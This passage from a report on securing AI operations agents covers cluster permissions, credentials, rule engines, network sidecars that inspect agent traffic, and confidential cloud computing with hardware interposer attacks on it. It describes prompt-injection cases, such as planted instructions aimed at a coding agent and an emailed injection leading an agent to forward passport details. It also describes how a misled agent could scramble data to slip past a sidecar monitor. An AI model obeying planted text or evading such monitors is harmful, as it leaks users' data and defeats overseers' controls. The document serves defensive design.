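In September 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an audit of these programs. *OperTraitors* (Yakim, 2026) describes a free tool that uses a language model to compare each operator's intended function with its permissions. Unit 42 found abandoned operators with excessive permissions in OperatorHub, a public catalogue. Developers often granted wildcard permissions, which cover every action or every type of resource, to make installation go smoothly. Palo Alto Networks has a commercial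 interest in these findings and advertises its own products beside them.

INCIBE's official record *CVE-2026-6389* (2026) describes an IBM Turbonomic component that could read every secret in a cluster, and gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. An attacker would first have to compromise the component or its service account, but could then steal credentials and perhaps take over the whole cluster.

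RBAC Atlas (2026), a separate open-source scan, examined 257 Kubernetes projects in June and found critical-risk permissions in 171 of them, or 84% of the 203 projects that request any permissions. The scan rates what a permission could do, not whether the program needs it. A backup program, for example, may have a good reason to read every secret. The scan therefore doesn't show how many projects break the rule of least privilege, and Unit 42's tool relies on a language model to make that judgement.

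Some operations agents hold the same kind of access. Adversa AI's *Komodor Agent Security Risks*, a security vendor's scorecard, counts 112 critical-risk permissions for one commercial product, including access to secrets across the cluster. Attackers have also become more interested in Kubernetes identities. Unit 42 reports that the Kubernetes attacks it observed, including the theft of access tokens, rose 282% in a year, though this figure depends on what the company's products can detect.

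Yakim expects AI agents to make excess permissions more dangerous. An ordinary operator follows fixed code, so a permission to delete databases may sit unused until an attacker breaks in. A language-model agent can try any action its tools and permissions allow, and may use a forgotten permission the first time it seems helpful.

### Credentials, isolation and review

A stolen long-lived key works until someone notices the theft and cancels it. If a credential covers one job and expires after 15 minutes, a thief can use it for at most that long and only for what the job required. AWS's DevOps Agent already receives temporary credentials of this kind for each approved change. For company-wide assistants, Goel suggests credentials that carry only the permissions of the user who made the request, so that nobody can use the agent to get access they don't already have.

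Agents also need their own identities, so that a company can give an agent fewer permissions than the engineer who starts it. AWS previewed such identities in December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). These identities are only as safe as the machine the agent runs on. *The Machine With Many Faces* (Garzi, 2026) demonstrates that an attacker with full control of a Kubernetes machine can take the identities of other programs running there.

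Short-lived credentials do little to stop a misled agent while they are still valid, since a single command can delete an environment. Isolation limits the damage by running each job in a fresh container with only the data it needs and no route to production, so a mistaken deletion destroys a disposable copy. The isolation must also cover anything the agent can start elsewhere, or the agent can escape its limits through a pipeline, as in Goel's second scenario.

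A real attack shows the value of restricting an agent's tools. Nirmata's *AI Bots Are Now Exploiting Your Automation* (2026) describes an attempt to plant instructions for a coding agent that ran on Claude. The model recognised and refused the instructions. It also had only read-only commands, so it could not have changed the project's files even if it had followed them. Nirmata sells security software for Kubernetes, but this point doesn't depend on its products.

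After the Cost Explorer failure, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. Review by a colleague is a stronger check than approval by the engineer who started the agent, because that engineer may be in a hurry and may already accept the agent's account of the problem. But it still depends on what the reviewer knows. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, and *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an agent had taken inaccurate advice from an old internal wiki. A reviewer who consulted the same wiki could have made the same mistake, and an attacker who edited a page could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

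Amazon disputes AI's role in these incidents too. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, and someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that an engineering team's error caused that one.

Staged autonomy means giving an agent more authority as its record grows. It might begin with read-only access, then make changes that are easy to reverse, and take on riskier work later. After n changes without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, so an operator would need around 3,000 clean changes to conclude that the rate was below 0.1%. Even that record would be weak evidence of how the agent would behave under attack, because it comes from ordinary inputs. Operators can let the agent restart a test server without approval early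 on, but deleting a production environment may always warrant a second person's approval.

### Rules for tool calls

In December 2026, AWS previewed Greenlight, a service that turns a company's written policies into fixed rules for agents (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*). It blocks tool calls that break those rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). The rules sit outside the agent, which can neither read nor change them, and Greenlight refuses tool calls by default.

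Greenlight uses logic to search the possible orders of tool calls for one that would break a rule, which an ordinary list of permissions does not do. For example, an agent might have good reasons to read customer records and to send email, but doing both could leak the records.

In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson points out that proving mathematically that a set of rules is consistent does not prove that the rules are right. A rule against deleting an environment would not stop an agent from reducing it to zero servers, which affects customers in much the same way, unless another rule forbade that too. The proofs also assume that tools report their results accurately. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", an action can satisfy every rule and still be unauthorised.

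### Checking an agent's traffic in the network

In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) propose a checkpoint between each agent and everything it contacts. The checkpoint is a sidecar, a separate program that runs beside the agent and intercepts its tool calls, requests to outside services and messages to other agents. The sidecar can let a request through, remove part of it, block it or ask a person to decide. A central control system, which the agents cannot alter, sends the rules to every sidecar.

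The design borrows from company networks, where a firewall enforces security rules instead of leaving this to each computer. An agent starts with no access. For each task, it receives a permission that specifies what kind of data it may send, where and for what purpose. The central system can withdraw this permission, and the agent cannot forge one.

#### Fixed rules and context

Fixed rules can enforce clear limits, such as which tools an agent may call, which addresses it may contact and how many requests it may make. They would have stopped the Microsoft agent from sending a screenshot to an unapproved text-recognition service, but they cannot stop an agent from sending too much information to an approved address.

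For that, Tran and colleagues turn to contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum. It judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting: who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. Medical details may properly go to a health service but not to a restaurant-booking service. The sidecar would run a check of this form on every transfer:

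check_flow(sender, recipient, task, labels)

The labels record what kind of data the request contains. Suppose an operations agent is investigating failed payments and opens a support ticket with the payment company. The fixed rules allow the ticket because the company is an approved recipient. The context check lets through the error codes and times but removes the customers' home addresses, which the company does not need for this task.

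Context checks are slower, so another component decides which requests need one, based on the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and the risk. This saves time but gives attackers another target, since a harmful request that looks routine would get only the fixed checks.

#### What encryption hides

A sidecar can check only the traffic that passes through it, so the operator must close every other route out of the agent's machine. The sidecar must also be able to read that traffic. Most services encrypt their connections, and a sidecar that forwards an encrypted connection without decrypting it sees only the connection's destination, timing and size. A request to list a company's servers and a request to delete them can go to the same cloud address and be of similar size. Neither the context check nor a rule against deletion would work on traffic the sidecar can't read.

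The sidecar must therefore receive each request before encryption, or decrypt it and encrypt it again. Either way, it handles readable copies of everything the agent sends, which makes the sidecar itself a valuable target. Tran and colleagues do not explain how their sidecar would deal with encryption, but they do note that a malicious sender of incoming traffic can choose a channel the sidecar cannot inspect. A misled agent could similarly scramble data before sending it. The sidecar could refuse anything it cannot read, but this would block some legitimate files.

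#### An untested design

Tran and colleagues report no prototype or experiment, so they give no figures for the delay the checks would add, the legitimate requests they would block or the attacks they would stop. They acknowledge that a context check relies partly on information from the agent, so an attacker who misleads the agent may also mislead the check. Their design also allows language models to carry out context checks, but planted text could then influence the model's decision, which is a weakness they criticise in other defences.

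The sidecar might not have prevented the Cost Explorer failure. Tran and colleagues suggest connecting it to a company's existing access controls, but at Amazon someone had misconfigured those controls. A separate rule against deleting production environments could have prevented the failure if the sidecar could read the request.

### What tight permissions cost

One objection to these limits is that a tightly restricted agent is not much use. Companies want operations agents partly to fix unusual faults, and those repairs are the hardest to list in advance. AWS's agent ran into this problem with the deleted firewall rule in Takayama's trial. Kubernetes developers grant wildcard permissions to avoid such failures.

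The objection applies most strongly to requiring human approval for every step. Goel rates this approach high for security but low for autonomy, and gives a rating of medium to high on both to rules that restrict tools by task and resource. These ratings are his judgements rather than measurements, but they fit his experiment, where most of the restricted agents still finished their work.

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, makes the opposite case, that a lack of trust is what keeps agents out of production. As Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, Garman uses the example of an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of steps. The chance that it completes 1,000 steps without an error is

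0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Garman, who was launching Greenlight at the time, put it at about 35%. The calculation treats every error as fatal, but agents can correct many of their own mistakes. Outside limits would not raise the 37%, because they do not make the agent more accurate. They turn some harmful errors into refused requests, which may make a company willing to let the agent work unattended.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the limits delay repairs. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 faults a year, and in 2% of them it has to wait 20 minutes for an engineer because it lacks a permission. The limits then add 400 minutes of disruption a year. A 13-hour failure lasts 780 minutes, so the limits make up for this if they prevent one such failure about every two years, assuming that a minute of disruption does the same harm in each case.

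Least privilege, properly applied, removes only permissions that the agent does not need, but nobody knows in advance everything an emergency will require. A company can therefore give the agent a small permanent set of permissions and let it request others for a single job. Engineers would then review a few unusual requests instead of a stream of routine ones, so they would easily notice a request to delete a production environment.

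## Protected cloud processing for data that leaves the device

Limiting an agent's permissions controls what it can send, but not what the receiving server does with the data. Ordinary encryption protects a request only in transit, because the server must decrypt it for the language model to process, and the server's operator can then read it. Apple and Google run services designed to prevent this, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies' own documents. The evidence against such protection comes from laboratory attacks on real hardware.

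### How Private Cloud Compute handles a request

Apple's phones and computers run small language models and send harder requests to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a group of servers that Apple introduced in 2024. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the design in detail but does not give the rule a device uses to decide whether to send a request, or specify whether that rule is learned. After deciding to send a request, the device builds it from the prompt, the choice of model and the model's settings.

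The device then checks the servers through attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which software a remote machine is running. Each server computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of its software and signs it. In simplified form:

evidence = Sign(server's identity key, hash of software, server's encryption key)

Apple certifies each server's identity key after inspecting the hardware. A device sends data to a server only if the certificate is valid and the hash of the server's software matches a release in Apple's public log. Changing the software changes the hash, so the device would not send data to an altered server.

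The device encrypts the request so that only a small set of approved servers can read it. The load balancers that distribute requests do not have the keys and can read only the details needed to choose a model, which identify neither the user nor the device. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address from Apple.

Apple still needs to know that each request is authorised, so the device attaches a single-use credential based on RSA blind signatures. These let an issuer sign a number without seeing it. The device takes a number m and multiplies it by rᵉ, where r is random and e is part of the issuer's public key. The issuer signs the result by raising it to a secret power d, and the device then divides by r:

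(m · rᵉ)ᵈ / r = mᵈ (mod n)

A toy example uses n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, though real keys are hundreds of digits long. A device with m = 5 and r = 2 submits 7 and gets back 28. Dividing by 2 gives 14, which is a valid signature on 5 because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, so it cannot link 5 and 14 to the device that requested the signature.

| Who is watching | Knows the device's network address? | Can read the request? |
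|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper near the device | Yes | No |
| Relay company | Yes | No |
| Apple's load balancer | No | No, only the routing details |
| PCC server | No | Yes, until it has replied |

The server deletes the user's data once it has replied. It also replaces its working memory areas periodically, in case a fault leaves data behind. It changes the encryption keys for its storage at every restart and does not save the old ones, so any data left there becomes unreadable. Engineers cannot log in remotely, even during an outage, and only a fixed set of approved logs and measurements can leave the server. The security company Trail of Bits pointed out in *PCC* (2024) that a provider can keep the promise to retain nothing when it answers requests, but not when it trains a model on them.

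A device can check that a server runs the software meant to delete its data, but it cannot confirm the deletion itself, so the public log of software releases is important. Apple can add releases to the log but cannot remove one without detection, so it could not hide that a harmful release had existed. However, Apple promises only to publish each release for inspection within 90 days of logging it, so a harmful release could handle requests for up to 90 days before outsiders could examine it.

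Some steps, such as inspecting a server before it enters service, depend on people. For Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's statement about its controls over server preparation from May 2025 to April 2026.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted in memory while a program is using it. The processor decrypts the data only inside the chip, in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that this separates the company that runs the chip from the manufacturer that secures it and the customer who controls the data. If an administrator or another customer on the same machine copied the memory, they would get only encrypted data.

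PCC and confidential computing differ mainly in how they treat the administrator. Confidential computing assumes that the administrator may be hostile and is meant to keep the data unreadable to them. Apple's original PCC design removes the administrator's access and opens all of the server's software to inspection. Edera, a company that sells security software, says that PCC protects communication with a server, while confidential computing protects data in use. This slightly oversimplifies the difference, since PCC also restricts what happens on the server.

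Apple combined the two approaches in June 2026, when it extended PCC to Google's data centres. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple's new Siri runs on a custom version of Google's Gemini model and on Nvidia chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that PCC in Google's data centres handles the most demanding tasks, including those in which an agent uses tools. This version of PCC combines confidential computing from Nvidia and Intel with Google's Titan security chip, and Apple's devices still accept only software that Apple has approved.

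Apple supplements the hardware protections by also applying its rules on inspection and administrator access to the host's software. This is because a hostile host may be able to see which parts of memory a program uses, even when the memory is encrypted. With a language model, this can reveal the prompt, because the step that splits text into tokens reads different places in memory for different words. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the service, and requires evidence from at least two independent manufacturers for the most sensitive components. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so the earliest users did not have all of them.

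#### Google's service and Mastercard's agents

Google launched its own service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes it as a protected system built on the company's AI chips, called TPUs. InfoQ (2025) reports that the system's ordinary processors use an AMD-based trusted execution environment. For the TPUs, Google built a hardened platform that it considers comparable. The platform runs only software that passes attestation and blocks administrator access. The machines also check one another before exchanging data, because a single request may pass through several of them.

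TechInformed reports that the first uses included suggestions on Pixel 10 phones and summaries of recordings, and that an outside auditor validated the initial design. Apple's public log allows a stronger check because any researcher can repeat it for each new release.

Companies can also use confidential computing for their own agents. In November 2026, Krishna Mayuram, an engineering executive at Mastercard, described running applications in confidential containers to protect data in use, as Anthony (2026) reports in *Cloud engineering teams must protect AI agent data in use*. Mastercard runs its systems on OpenShift, a version of Kubernetes, and Mayuram said that agents, like other applications, need to grow and shrink with demand. The company adds guardrails at each stage from development to deployment. This account comes from a trade-show interview with one executive, so it shows that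 a large payment company is interested in the approach but not how well the protection works.

### What a protected server cannot fix

A device can still send data that should have stayed on it if planted text misleads its router or its software silently falls back to another model. A protected server, unlike an ordinary cloud server, keeps a curious operator from reading that data. A router therefore needs separate rules for what it may send to attested servers and to ordinary ones.

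Attestation identifies the program a server is running but does not make that program trustworthy. If a prompt injection in an email leads an agent on a protected server to forward the user's passport details, every attestation check still passes because the server is running the software Apple or Google approved. This risk matters more now that PCC runs agents that use tools.

The size and timing of traffic also remain visible, and Apple's five requirements for PCC do not include hiding them. A two-megabyte upload, for example, is more likely to contain a photograph than a short question. If the device handles some subjects locally and sends others to the cloud, traffic alone may reveal something about the subject, as routing records did in Chen's study.

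Padding every message to the same size would hide its length but greatly increase the amount of data sent. A 2 kB question padded to 1 MB would use about 500 times as much data. Padding each message to one of a few standard sizes would use less data but reveal its approximate length.

### Reading encrypted memory with a circuit board

Three attacks published in 2025 showed that someone who can open a server may be able to defeat confidential computing cheaply. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module.

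The interposer works because server processors use deterministic memory encryption:

ciphertext = Encrypt(key, memory address, data)

The same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. If a program repeatedly stores "yes" or "no" at one address, an observer without the key sees two different ciphertexts, and learns which is which once the program stores an answer the observer already knows.

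WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used this weakness to build a dictionary that matched ciphertexts to their contents. It targeted Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

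Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, tampers with memory as well as reading it. Its interposer, a board that cost less than €50, maps two addresses to the same physical location, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor does not protect. The attacker can also restore old ciphertext, which the processor will accept as current. The interposer can behave normally at first and start redirecting addresses later (The Hacker News, 2025).

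The third attack, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), extended the WireTap method to DDR5, the newer type of server memory. The researchers built their interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What it does | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
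| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Reads memory traffic | An Intel SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects memory addresses | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Reads memory traffic | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

#### From repeated ciphertexts to a forged attestation

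The interposer in TEE.fail can monitor only one memory channel, but Intel's protection requires at least eight memory modules to turn on. Chuang and colleagues therefore changed the operating system to route the data they wanted through the monitored channel, and forced the processor to fetch that data from memory instead of its cache. The attack requires both full control of the server's software and access to its motherboard, and a dishonest operator would have both.

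They then watched the processor sign a message. Each signature uses a new secret number, k. The program works through k a few bits at a time, looking up each group of bits in a table of prepared values. With groups of four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit number takes 64 lookups. The attacker records the ciphertext of each entry as the program fills the table, then matches the later lookups to those entries to recover k.

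With k, one signature is enough to calculate the signing key:

signing key = (s · k − h) / r (mod n)

Here r and s are the two public halves of the signature, h is the hash of the message, and n is a public constant of the signature scheme.

The stolen key came from a machine that Intel's attestation system rated as fully up to date. Chuang and colleagues could use it to sign false evidence for unprotected programs. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran a language-model application that passed the checks while unprotected. A user who relied on those checks would have encrypted private prompts and sent them to the attacker.

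Some attacks need no access to the motherboard. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's protection for virtual machines, cites a 2026 attack that used only software to extract a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors.

### The makers' replies

Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that it does not claim its memory encryption stops physical attacks of this kind, and that it would not issue an official vulnerability record. Intel kept to that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also says that physical attacks are out of scope and that it plans no fix.

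Intel recommends an optional integrity check on newer processors, which can help against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM. The check would not stop an attacker from comparing ciphertexts, because the same data would still produce the same ciphertext.

The makers' position is consistent with their technical documents, but it fits poorly with how people use the technology. KU Leuven notes that cloud providers deploy it to protect data even from themselves, yet their maintenance staff can open the servers. If customers must trust the provider to guard the machine, the hardware mainly protects against remote attackers, other customers and administrators who cannot get into the building.

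A full repair would need new hardware. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers changed the encryption on every write, so repeated data did not produce repeated ciphertext. That design supported only 512 MB of protected memory, and Intel moved to the weaker method to support 1 TB on servers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that Intel discontinued the earlier design partly for performance reasons, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

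Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers check where a processor is, or accept only processors known to be in secure places. *TEE Anchor* proposes having an organisation endorse the machines.

Apple's record of Google's machines could serve the same purpose. An attestation forged with a stolen Intel key should fail if the machine is not in the record. Evidence from a second manufacturer also helps if both pieces come from the same computer, which was not the case with the borrowed Nvidia attestation. Neither measure would stop someone from fitting an interposer to a machine that is in the record.

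### Unattended edge sites

Apple's threat model for its own servers includes a skilled attacker with physical access. Apple photographs the components in high resolution during manufacture, seals each server, activates a tamper switch and inspects the machine again on arrival at the data centre, where an independent observer monitors the inspection. Google's measures include custom motherboards, which Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes as protecting against physical attacks.

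Apple also tries to limit what an attacker gains by compromising a single server. Suppose ten of 5,000 servers, picked at random for each request, can decrypt it. An attacker who controls one server could then decrypt at most 0.2% of requests, or about 15 a year for someone who sends 20 a day. The attacker cannot choose whose requests these are, although a prompt may well contain the sender's name.

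An edge server may sit in a shop's back room or a cabinet beside a mobile mast, unguarded and with no staff present for weeks. An intruder could have the 45 minutes that the WireTap attack needed, and the Battering RAM attack leaves no trace, according to KU Leuven. The attacker may also be the shop's owner, who already has access to the server.

Large numbers make this worse. If each of 500 sites has a 0.1% chance a year of an undetected intrusion, and the intrusions are independent, the chance of at least one is

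1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

An intrusion at one site can also affect others. If the service accepts any genuine processor, an attacker who extracts an attestation key from a processor in one cabinet can use it to pass off other machines as protected. A list of approved processors would limit the damage, but the service would still accept the stolen key because the processor it came from would be on the list.

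Spreading requests at random also works poorly at the edge. A device uses an edge server because it is close, so it may have only one or two to choose from, and an attacker can target a neighbourhood's requests by choosing the site that serves it. The operator could install a switch that erases the server's keys when someone opens the case, and require a fresh inspection before the server can rejoin the service. Both measures would make hundreds of small sites more expensive to run, and a false alarm would take a site out of service until someone visited it.

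A placement agent could consider physical security as well as speed. In the earlier camera example, the cloud was 30 ms slower than the edge server. That delay might be worth accepting for pictures of the office if the edge server stood in an unlocked cupboard and the cloud server was attested and guarded.
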